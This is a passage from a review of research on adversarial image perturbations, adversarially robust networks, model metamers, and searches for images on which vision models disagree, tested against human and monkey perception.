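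Robust training discourages a network from relying on small, fine changes, so it should reduce this kind of error. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a partial match between a robust network and a viewer can be enough for the network's pictures to affect neurons or people, so such an effect doesn't show that the two divide images into categories in the same way.

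### Models of human brain scans

Researchers rarely record from single neurons in people. Many models of the human visual system therefore rely on functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested how easily small perturbations disrupt encoding models based on functional MRI. The models used existing scans of four people and covered regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places.

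The researchers kept the perturbations below the level that people could detect in a pilot experiment. In one model of the face region, such a perturbation moved the prediction for a face far outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Models built on robust networks were much more stable. Perturbations made with standard models often failed to affect other models, while those made with robust models transferred better and changed the image in more meaningful ways.

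In a related conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) found that robust training made predictions of brain responses less accurate. Letting each prediction depend on fewer of a standard network's features made it more stable without making it less accurate.

McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone viewing the perturbed pictures. They argue that a good model's predictions shouldn't change when people can't see any difference, but this assumes that the brain's responses don't change either. Gaziv and colleagues found large changes in monkey IT cortex responses to nearly invisible perturbations. Averaging over the many neurons in a voxel might hide such changes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. However, a model isn't wrong just because it reacts to an invisible perturbation.

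### Altered faces shown to monkeys and people

Yuan and colleagues recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and asked people to classify the same kinds of picture. The hardest task was altering a human face to pass for a monkey's.

The simplest of several methods blended the picture with the most similar monkey face. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one category into another. A third used an encoding model of 22 neurons to optimise the picture so that its predicted response pattern matched that for monkey faces. To score the results, the researchers trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only the recorded neural responses. It was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces.

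The table shows how often this classifier labelled an altered human face as a monkey's. The figures are for the strongest alterations, which had a root-mean-square change in pixel values of about 28 out of 255.

| Alteration | Classified as a monkey |
|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21% |
| Optimised on the neural model | 19% |
| Mixed with a monkey face, after alignment | 16% |
| Mixed with a monkey face, without alignment | 10% |
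| CycleGAN alteration flipped upside down (control) | 16% |
| Next best control | 4% |

The neural model gave the search little advantage. It did about as well as CycleGAN here, and when the researchers turned monkey faces into human ones or random noise into faces, simple mixing worked best. The encoding models also failed to predict how neurons would respond to the altered pictures, although the one used in the search had explained about 40% of the variation in responses to ordinary pictures.

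People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and had no time limit for their answer. Their choices agreed with the neural responses about as closely as differences between individuals allowed. Perturbations optimised on 14 image classifiers, similar to those of Elsayed and colleagues, had essentially no effect on either people or neurons. The small preferences that Veerabadran and colleagues later found are consistent with this result, because comparing two versions of the same photograph side by side is a more sensitive test.

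The flipped CycleGAN pictures are an exception to the agreement between neurons and people. The neural classifier labelled 16% of them as monkeys, but the human results suggest people did not see monkey faces in them. Yuan and colleagues think the flipped alterations still contained features the neurons respond to.

### From a firing neuron to something seen

A neuron's strong response to a picture shows that the picture contains something the neuron responds to, but it doesn't show what the animal sees. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. If an evolved picture drove that neuron even harder, it wouldn't follow that the monkey sees all three.

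What an animal sees presumably depends on many neurons together. Suppose a viewer's answer depends on the summed activity of 10,000 equally important neurons that vary independently. The sum's standard deviation is then 100 times that of one neuron, so raising one neuron's activity by 5 of its standard deviations raises the sum by only 0.05 of the sum's standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for pairs of photographs, the viewer would then pick the altered version about 51.4% of the time. A perturbation that also shifted thousands of other neurons in the same direction could completely change what the viewer sees, but researchers can't tell the two cases apart by recording from ten sites.

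When a perturbed photograph looks unchanged to researchers, they also can't assume that neurons respond to it as before. Gaziv and colleagues found that monkeys' neurons can respond very differently to such photographs. The monkeys may have noticed a difference, or the change may not have affected the rest of their visual system.

To link neurons to what an animal perceives, researchers have to manipulate the neurons while the animal does a task. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses a model to guide electrical stimulation of a monkey's cortex during a recognition task. Changes in the monkey's choices are more direct evidence of what it perceives than firing rates alone, although a monkey, like a person in a forced-choice experiment, may change its answer without seeing anything different.

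## Networks trained to resist small image changes, 2019 to 2025

The robust networks that controlled monkeys' neurons so well were produced by adversarial training. At every step of training, this method slightly alters photographs to make the network misclassify them, then trains the network on the altered photographs with their correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues had tried something similar, but they retrained a finished network with their fooling images added as a new class.

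Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a minimax problem, in which one optimisation works against another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, θ is the list of the network's weights, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The perturbation δ can be anything up to a size limit ε, called the budget. Training repeats three steps.

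1. Starting near a photograph, the program follows the gradient for a few steps to find a perturbation that increases the loss. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, the program shrinks it to fit.
2. It adds the perturbation to the photograph and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the original label.
3. It moves on to the next photographs and attacks the adjusted network.

The first step only approximates the worst perturbation. To check this approximation, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended with similar losses and no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find perturbations with a much higher loss.

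### Why this removes some exploitable errors

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a simple model. A network must tell cats from dogs using one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Because the sign of that average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, ordinary training favours the weak features.

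An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong animal. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's normal variation, but together they reduce the network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it. A network can withstand the attack only by ignoring the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

A search for cat-like pictures would exploit the same weak features, because they raise the score most for a given amount of change. Once adversarial training has removed them, the search has to change the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues expect this to bring networks closer to people, who also ignore very small changes to an image. However, the training doesn't ensure that the strong feature is one people use.

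In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report that changing an image to raise a standard network's score for a class usually produces a grainy version of the original, while doing so with an adversarially trained network produces an image that looks strikingly like the class. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, another way of making a classifier robust, so it isn't limited to adversarial training.

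### How large is a budget of 30?

The experiments on people mostly used an ℓ2 budget, which limits the ordinary straight-line distance between two images:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between an all-black and an all-white image is √150,528, or about 388. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

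An ℓ2 budget of 30 lets the program change every value by about 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The limit of 32 in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues would allow an ℓ2 distance of up to 49 in an image of this size. The program can also concentrate its changes in part of the image. It could change each value in a tenth of the image by about 62, or turn a black square of 17 × 17 pixels completely white.

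People hardly notice any effect on the object when the change is random. According to the supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise within this budget raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, well within the margin of error. Gaziv and colleagues therefore took 30 as the upper end of the range in which researchers had assumed human recognition was stable.

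### Model metamers

Adversarial perturbations exploit a network's excessive sensitivity to changes that people ignore. Adversarial training doesn't directly address the opposite error, in which a network ignores changes that people consider important. A search can exploit this error too. If static and a photograph of a dog produce the same response, a search guided by that response can't favor the photograph.

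Model metamers test for this. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they are physically different but look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same responses at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, a program starts with random noise and uses the gradient to adjust it until the responses nearly match. Later stages work only from that stage's output, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

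*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) found that people could recognise metamers from the early layers of image and sound networks but not those from the deeper layers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to many more networks. About twenty people in each image experiment sorted pictures into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

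Ten standard image networks showed the same pattern across layers. Metamers from the first stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people named them easily. Recognition declined with depth and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise, although the networks still classified them correctly. Two of the ten networks had held the top two places on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so predicting those responses well didn't prevent the mismatch with human recognition.

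Training without labels didn't make metamers from a network's deep layers recognisable to people, and neither did training on pictures with altered textures to make the network rely more on shape. Adversarial training made these metamers significantly more recognisable in all five image networks that Feather and colleagues tried, though still less so than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit. Favouring smooth images when generating a standard network's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but helped less than adversarial training.

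The researchers then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that people failed to recognise were mostly ones that other networks also failed to recognise. Many of a standard network's invariances are therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these. Using several networks may also help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a program that switches to a different network every few steps, and reports recognisable metamers even from late layers.

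A more robust network isn't necessarily a better proxy for human perception. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's resistance to attack and how recognisable its metamers were to people. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. The one designed to lose less information when shrinking its internal images had much more recognisable metamers.

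### Perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether robust networks could guide a search for small image changes that affect people. They used four versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The search followed gradients, as the attacks in adversarial training do, and made the images without human involvement. In the first experiment, the program increased the loss for the correct category to produce any wrong answer. In the second, it reduced the loss for a chosen wrong category, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.

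The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 200. Participants then had unlimited time to choose one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers used catch trials showing a plain circle or triangle to correct the scores for careless answers. The correction was small because the median participant made no errors on these trials.

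With the guide trained at 3 and a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect at the same budget. The guides trained at 1 and 10 both worked less well than the one trained at 3.

The 90% figure is weak evidence on its own, because people guessing among nine buttons would avoid the original category 89% of the time even if the perturbation had simply made every picture unrecognisable. The second experiment rules this out as the full explanation, since at the same budget people chose the prescribed category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The true baseline is even lower, because people rarely need to guess when they can recognise the picture. They mislabelled 11.6% of unaltered photographs, so each of the eight wrong answers would come up about 1.5% of the time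 on average.

Blending in a real photograph of the target animal at a budget of 30 didn't change which animal people named. If two photographs are 130 apart, that budget allows a blend with about 23% of the target photograph. The researchers estimate that blending would need a budget of about 47 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. With the guide trained at 3, a budget of about 9 was enough, and with the guide trained at 10, about 11.

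The advantage of an intermediate training budget agrees with a result from other networks. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the image changes that raise a classifier's score with those that make an image more typical of natural pictures. The two were most similar for moderately robust networks. Weak features probably still dominate in networks with very little robustness, while networks with too much may have to ignore features that people use.

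The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the main experiment. All four rows use a budget of 30 and the guide trained at 3.

| Starting picture | People naming the target |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the nine categories | 60% |
| Photographs of the same categories from another source | 51% |
| Miscellaneous photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

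Noise probably gave the highest figure because it contains no other animal to compete with the target. But some of the pictures made from noise weren't convincing, so the forced choice may have inflated the figure. The researchers could also steer people toward categories the guide had no output for, such as koalas and lobsters, by matching the guide's average internal response to 60 photographs of each, though this was less effective on average.

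### How people compared with a second network

To compare people's sensitivity with a network's, Gaziv and colleagues trained a second copy of each guide from different random starting weights. Testing the guide itself would have been unfair because the program had designed the perturbations for it. With the guide trained at 3, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second copy did to show the same effect. The gap was far larger for the standard network, whose perturbations strongly affected its copy but barely affected people.

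The result shows only that human recognition is at least this sensitive, not that people are twice as robust as the network. The second copy had the same design and training data as the guide, so a perturbation made for one suited the other much better than it suited a person. If researchers could follow gradients through a human brain, they might find smaller perturbations that work just as well.

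At a budget of 20, the perturbations changed people's answers about as often after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. The very brief displays that Elsayed and colleagues relied on were therefore unnecessary here, probably because the search had weakened the evidence for the original animal.

### A fooled viewer or a different picture?

Gaziv and colleagues interpret the result as a weakness in human vision. They call the perturbations "wormholes" because a short step through the space of possible images takes a viewer from one category to a very different one. This reading depends on the step being small. The altered dog photograph is only 30 away from the original, while a typical cat photograph is 130 away. Random changes of the same size barely affect people's answers, so it is surprising that a carefully chosen one can override most of the picture.

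The other interpretation is that the program has drawn a cat. Pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Two short pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a person who then reads "8" has not been fooled. Similarly, a program that can concentrate its changes on a face can redraw the eyes and ears and fade conflicting features. If the finished picture contains a cat's face, "cat" is a correct description, even though the original photograph showed a dog.

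Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran into the same problem when measuring how robust classifiers are in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then tried to classify those images.

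The team judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning that they no longer showed their original class clearly enough to justify the label. In 39% of these, or about 280 images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. One attacked photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The rest of the invalid images were ambiguous. When the label no longer fits the picture, a network that predicts a different class hasn't made a mistake, and a benchmark that counts it as one understates the network's robustness.

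But Bartoldson and colleagues also write that such attacks show "brittleness in human visual perception". It is hard to hold both views about the same picture. People who say it shows a bird have brittle perception only if they are wrong, and in that case the picture must still show the original animal and the old label is valid.

Their numbers are also rough, because the sample was three people who knew the project, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misclassify some of the originals. Still, others have noticed the same effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attacked picture of a house that both the model and people overwhelmingly classified as a road. The paper questions the usual assumption that a change of at most 8 out of 255 can never alter what a picture shows.

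Sinapayen and Watanabe's definition of an illusion requires that the viewer be able to confirm the error by other means. No measurement shows that an altered picture is "really" a dog, and the only evidence that it is one is the file's history. The second reading therefore fits better for pictures that people confidently name as the new animal, and it is wrong to say that those people were fooled.

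This matters less for judging the proxy. A search raised the network's score for "cat", and people were then willing to call the result a cat. Under either reading, that is successful transfer, the opposite of proxy exploitation. But Reznik and colleagues found in 2026 that robust networks still often wrongly predict which category people will choose.

Gaziv and colleagues' participants answered by pressing one of nine buttons, which couldn't distinguish between the two readings. An experimenter could test them on individual pictures by letting people study an altered picture for as long as they liked, describe it in their own words, and mark the parts that make it look like a cat, then showing those parts alone to new viewers. If the new viewers also saw a cat's ear or whiskers, the program must have drawn them. If they saw nothing cat-like in any of the parts, the first group's answer would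 look more like an error.

### Using the same networks to teach people

A robust network can also make a picture look more like what it already shows. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues used the same optimisation as Gaziv and colleagues, but to raise the score for the correct category. They showed people animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and asked them to choose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on versions enhanced with a budget of 20. Three standard methods of improving contrast or lighting changed the pixels more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

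The network's score for the correct category also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the photograph that was answered correctly had the higher score 72% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%.

L-WISE combines difficulty scoring and image enhancement in a short course for beginners. In three experiments, people learned to identify four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Most categories had random Greek names so that the names gave no clues. People trained on 128 pictures and saw the correct answer after each one. The L-WISE group started with the pictures the network scored as easiest, which the program enhanced with a budget of 8. The pictures then became harder and the enhancement weaker, and the last quarter of the training used unenhanced pictures. Everyone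 then took a test on 40 new, unaltered pictures.

Talbot and colleagues report accuracy gains of 33% to 72%, measured relative to the original margin above chance. For skin lesions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, average accuracy rose from 38% to 47%. This nine-point rise is 72% of the original margin of about 13 points. Training also took 20% to 23% less time because people answered faster.

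To find out which part of the course helped, the researchers tested each part separately, with the pictures in order or shuffled.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest enhancement first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier ones first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier ones, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier ones first (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

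Enhancement alone worked if it faded over time. Choosing easier photographs and showing them unaltered in random order worked just as well. The full method did slightly better than these two, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also saved a little more time.

The second row has some bearing on whether the perturbed pictures fool people. The learners began with no idea what the moths looked like, and they did better afterward on unaltered photographs. The enhancement must therefore have drawn their attention to real features of the species, such as the dark spot on each wing of *Idaea biselata*, which the program enlarged. When the same kind of optimisation turns a dog into a cat, it is probably adding or strengthening real features of cats, which favours the view that the picture has changed.

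A real feature can still be misleading if the network exaggerates it. When allowed to make large changes to pictures of benign moles, the program turned them into similar smooth, uniform blobs. This sharpens the contrast with melanomas, which tend to be irregular, but many harmless moles aren't smooth and uniform. Most of the skin photographs also came from people with pale skin, so the program may teach learners to recognize melanoma on pale skin but miss it on darker skin.

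## Searching for images on which two models disagree, 2008 to 2026

Searches guided by robust networks can find pictures that change what most people report, but each of those searches maximised the score of a single proxy. Another kind of search uses two proxies and looks for pictures on which their predictions conflict. The predictions can't both be right, so people's judgement of such a picture counts against at least one proxy.

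Researchers who search for disagreement want to find the proxies' errors, which would spoil an ordinary search. They also don't need a correct label in advance, because people supply it afterwards. An adversarial attack assumes that the original label still fits the altered picture, which wasn't always true of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Holding one model still

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, developed the idea for models that give each picture a single number, such as its contrast or quality. Their method compares two models, A and B, as follows.

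1. Choose a starting picture and calculate both scores.
2. Change the picture to make B's score as high as possible while keeping A's score fixed. Then start again and make B's score as low as possible.
3. Show people the two resulting pictures and ask which has more contrast or better quality.
4. Repeat with the roles of A and B reversed.

If people can easily tell which picture is better, model A is wrong, because it gave both the same score.

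Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One model says that perceived contrast depends on the difference in brightness, and the other says that it depends on the difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose the screen's brightness runs from 10 to 100 and the starting picture is a square of 40 on a background of 20. The method produces these two pairs:

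| Held constant | First picture | Second picture | Other model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, at 20 | 30 on 10 | 100 on 80 | 2 and 0.25 |
| Ratio, at 1 | 100 on 50 | 20 on 10 | 50 and 10 |

If people see much more contrast in 30 on 10 than in 100 on 80, the difference model fails, so two questions can replace a long series of ratings.

With photographs, the search follows a modified gradient:

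G = G_B − (G_B · G_A / G_A · G_A) G_A

where G_A and G_B are the gradients of the two scores. The subtraction removes the part of B's gradient that would change A's score, and a small correction after each step returns A's score to its starting value.

To compare two measures of how badly a distorted photograph differs from the original, Wang and Simoncelli searched for images on which the measures disagreed. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Five observers, one of them a researcher on the project, judged 200 pairs of images twice each. With slight distortion, they did no better than guessing. With stronger distortion, they easily picked the better of two pictures that had the same squared error, so squared error had missed a visible difference in quality.

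Observers agreed much less about pairs with the same SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli conclude that SSIM is the better model, although both models had visible failures. The disagreement affects how to interpret the result, because an average near 50% can mean either that nobody sees a difference or that people see one and have opposite preferences.

The method can refute a model but can't prove one correct. If people can tell a pair of images apart, the pair is a valid counterexample to the model held constant, however the search found it. A pair they can't tell apart is only weak evidence for that model, partly because the search may have stopped before it reached the most extreme image.

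Later versions select images instead of synthesising them. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. compared 16 image-quality models using pairs chosen from 94,880 distorted photographs. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the approach to classifiers by searching a large unlabelled collection for photographs on which they strongly disagree. Selection keeps the pictures natural, but it can find only disagreements that the collection contains.

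### Two classifiers and one picture

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised pictures that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes. For a picture that model A should call a 3 and model B a 7, the simplest version of their score is

c = min{P_A(3), P_B(7)}

If A gives "3" a probability of 0.95 and B gives "7" a probability of 0.60, the score is the lower value, 0.60, so the search can raise it only by increasing B's probability for "7". The full version also requires each model to give the other's digit a low probability, because some models can detect several digits at once. Each search started from random noise and followed the gradient.

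The first experiment used pictures made for all 36 pairs of nine models trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit. They could give every digit a rating of zero.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, most of the pictures looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. One of those classifiers had also been trained on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit, but it still detected digits in unrecognisable pictures.

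The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model called ABS (analysis by synthesis). It learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a picture by how well each digit's model accounts for it. When the search found images on which ABS and an ordinary classifier disagreed, people almost always saw the digit ABS had predicted. This result supports Nguyen and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a model that estimates how probable a picture is might be harder to fool.

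ABS also differs from most of the other models in having a separate network for each digit. To test whether this explained its success, Golan and colleagues trained ten ordinary classifiers, one per digit. The resulting model had no visible advantage over the single classifier, and in pictures designed to make it and ABS disagree, people still saw the digit that ABS assigned.

The second experiment used seven models trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. Sixty people took part, in two groups that each saw a different set of 420 synthesised pictures. JEM-20, which was trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are, predicted people's judgements best overall. It did better than a model with the same architecture trained only to classify.

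ABS and JEM-20 did not win every comparison. On the synthesised CIFAR-10 pictures alone, JEM-20 did not predict people's answers significantly better than two robust networks did. On ordinary digits, ABS predicted people's answers less well than the ordinary classifiers did, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs a standard classifier predicted them best. The instructions in the second experiment also told participants that every picture contained hints of at least one category. This discouraged them from answering that they saw nothing, which would have counted against both models.

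Kriegeskorte nevertheless takes the results as evidence that human vision combines quick classification with generative processes. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, he adds that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", so the winning model is only the best of those tested.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of the average person would fail to predict some answers. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that disagreement. Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound for it.

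The lower bound comes from predicting each person's answer from the answers of everyone else who saw the picture. It is slightly too low, because a small group gives only a rough estimate of what people in general would say. The upper bound includes the person's own answer in the prediction, which makes it slightly too high.

Suppose ten people classify a picture, and eight say "lion" and two say "ship". Predicting the majority answer is right for eight of the ten, or 80%, whether or not the majority includes the vote of the person being predicted. If the vote is five to five, the full group has no majority, and the usual rule gives half a point per person, or 50%. But without one "lion" voter, the other nine favour "ship" by five to four, and vice versa, so the prediction is wrong for every person and the lower bound for that picture is 0%.

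Golan and colleagues measured correlations between ratings rather than shares of correct predictions, but the principle is the same. Every model in both experiments scored significantly below the lower bound of the ceiling. A low ceiling doesn't explain these scores, because other people's ratings were clearly better predictors than any model.

### Faces that separate the models

Models that differ greatly can seem similar when tested on ordinary pictures. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same basic architecture on different tasks, including recognising people, classifying objects and working out the shape, texture and lighting that produced a face. In each trial, one of 864 participants arranged six pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two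 faces in each pair looked, and the researchers compared that order with each network's.

For randomly chosen faces seen from the front, no network did significantly better than any other. When the researchers chose pairs of faces to make the networks disagree, two networks did worse than the other four. Both had been trained only on synthetic faces, one to recognise identities and the other to reconstruct images.

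The gap between the best networks and the noise ceiling also grew. Some drop in performance is expected when researchers select pairs on which the models disagree, because conflicting predictions can't all be right. But a network that judged faces as people do would have stayed near the ceiling, and none did.

The best network also depended on the kind of face. A network trained to identify people in real photographs was clearly the best on random photorealistic faces but among the worst on synthetic faces shown from varying angles. Someone choosing a proxy would therefore have to test it on the kind of picture the search will produce.

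### Pictures on the border between two digits

Many of Golan and colleagues' pictures looked like noise, which makes people's answers hard to interpret. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits to keep the pictures digit-like. After each denoising step, the program adjusted the picture along a gradient. The goal was to make one classifier undecided between two digits for half of the pictures, and to make two classifiers confidently choose different digits for the other half.

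The fitness function also used another network's scores to favour pictures that people would accept as digits. The researchers had trained this network on 276 people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?", and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's.

Wei and colleagues then recruited 400 people to name the digits. They excluded 154 who made too many mistakes on ordinary digits, which left 246 people, 19,943 pictures and 116,715 answers. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers were one or both of the intended digits.

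A picture counted as a full success if each of the two digits also received at least 10% of the answers. Each picture had only about six answers, so one person disagreeing with the other five was enough to meet this condition, and some of the successes may come from accidental answers. The success rate also depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for pairs such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, but below 3% for 7 and 8.

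To measure how divided people were, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of people who chose each digit. If everyone agrees, H is 0, and if people split evenly between two digits, it is 1. The same formula applied to a classifier's probabilities gives the classifier's uncertainty.

Before fine-tuning, one of the classifiers, a small version of the VGG network, was a poor guide to human uncertainty. The rank correlation between its entropy and people's was 0.08. After the researchers fine-tuned it on people's answers, the correlation on held-out pictures was 0.74. Fine-tuning also improved predictions of individual answers by about 20 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

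Fine-tuning separately for each participant added about 5 points. It improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, mainly on pictures that divided the group. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people, not only random variation in their answers.

The gains were smaller for natural images in nine classes, at about 4 points for the group and another 2 for individuals. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the researchers adjusted the classifiers themselves for digits but only a new final layer on a fixed network for natural images.

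### Pictures made to divide two people

Once each person has their own network, a search can look for pictures on which two people should disagree. Wei and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with 18 participants, arranged in 18 pairs. Each participant first classified about 500 digits, and the researchers fine-tuned a network on the answers. For each pair, the program then made about 180 pictures that the two participants' networks classified as different digits.

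The two people chose different target digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of pictures. Among the pictures that divided them, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

The second result is more informative. Two people who guess between a 4 and a 9 will disagree half the time, even if they see the picture the same way, but guessing can't explain why each person tends to choose the digit that their own network predicted.

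The combined effect is still modest. Suppose, using invented starting values, that two models disagreed on 20% of the pictures in the first set, and that half of those disagreements were in the intended direction. The reported gains would raise these figures to 23% and 62%, so the share of all pictures that worked as planned would rise from 10% to about 14%. Most pictures would still lack the intended effect, despite the noticeable gain in direction.

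### An evolutionary search for disagreement

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks place the boundaries between categories where people do. They used four strong robust classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two based on self-attention (ViT-B and Swin-L). They generated images with BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet photographs to turn random numbers and a class label into an image.

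The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tracks a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C that describes the shape of the sampling distribution. Each generation has five steps.

1. The algorithm draws 22 candidates, u = m + σ · N(0, C), where N(0, C) is a random draw from a normal distribution with that covariance.
2. BigGAN turns each candidate into a picture, and two classifiers score it.
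3. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. It stretches C along the directions in which the best candidates differed from the old mean.
5. It increases σ if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduces it if they tend to cancel out.

Each candidate is a list of 130 numbers. The first 128 are BigGAN's random input, which the program scales down if it grows larger than BigGAN's typical training inputs. The last two set the mixture of two classes, such as lion and container ship. Equal values give an even mixture, while values of 3 and 0 give 73% of one class and 27% of the other.

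CMA-ES suits a search with only 130 parameters. The covariance matrix that sets the shape of its sampling distribution has 8,515 distinct entries, compared with about 8.4 million for 4,096 parameters, so the algorithm has a better chance of learning a useful shape. In Wang and Ponce's searches with 4,096 parameters, the shape hardly changed.

To make the first classifier see class A and the second see class B, the search minimises

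L = −log P₁(A) − log P₂(B)

If both probabilities are 0.9, L is 0.21. If they are 0.99 and 0.1, L is 2.31, so a high probability from only one classifier gives a poor score. Because the calculation uses only the classifiers' outputs, the method would also work on a commercial system that returns probabilities but whose weights are secret.

The main search covered six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, drawn from eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The researchers ran each combination eight times, for a total of 2,688 runs. Each run lasted up to 500 generations and scored up to 11,000 pictures, and the program then generated the final picture from the mean of the distribution. After a few extra runs to fill gaps, the researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, or 1,008 in all.

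Sixty people each classified 168 of the pictures, and ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

### Why the networks averaged 50%

The table shows how often each network predicted people's answers to the 504 pictures made with it.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
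| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

On the same pictures, the majority answer of the other participants was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks averaged 50%, but the design guarantees that average however people respond. The two networks behind each picture always predict opposite answers, and people could choose only those two, so every answer matches exactly one network. The 10,080 answers therefore produce 20,160 comparisons and 10,080 matches.

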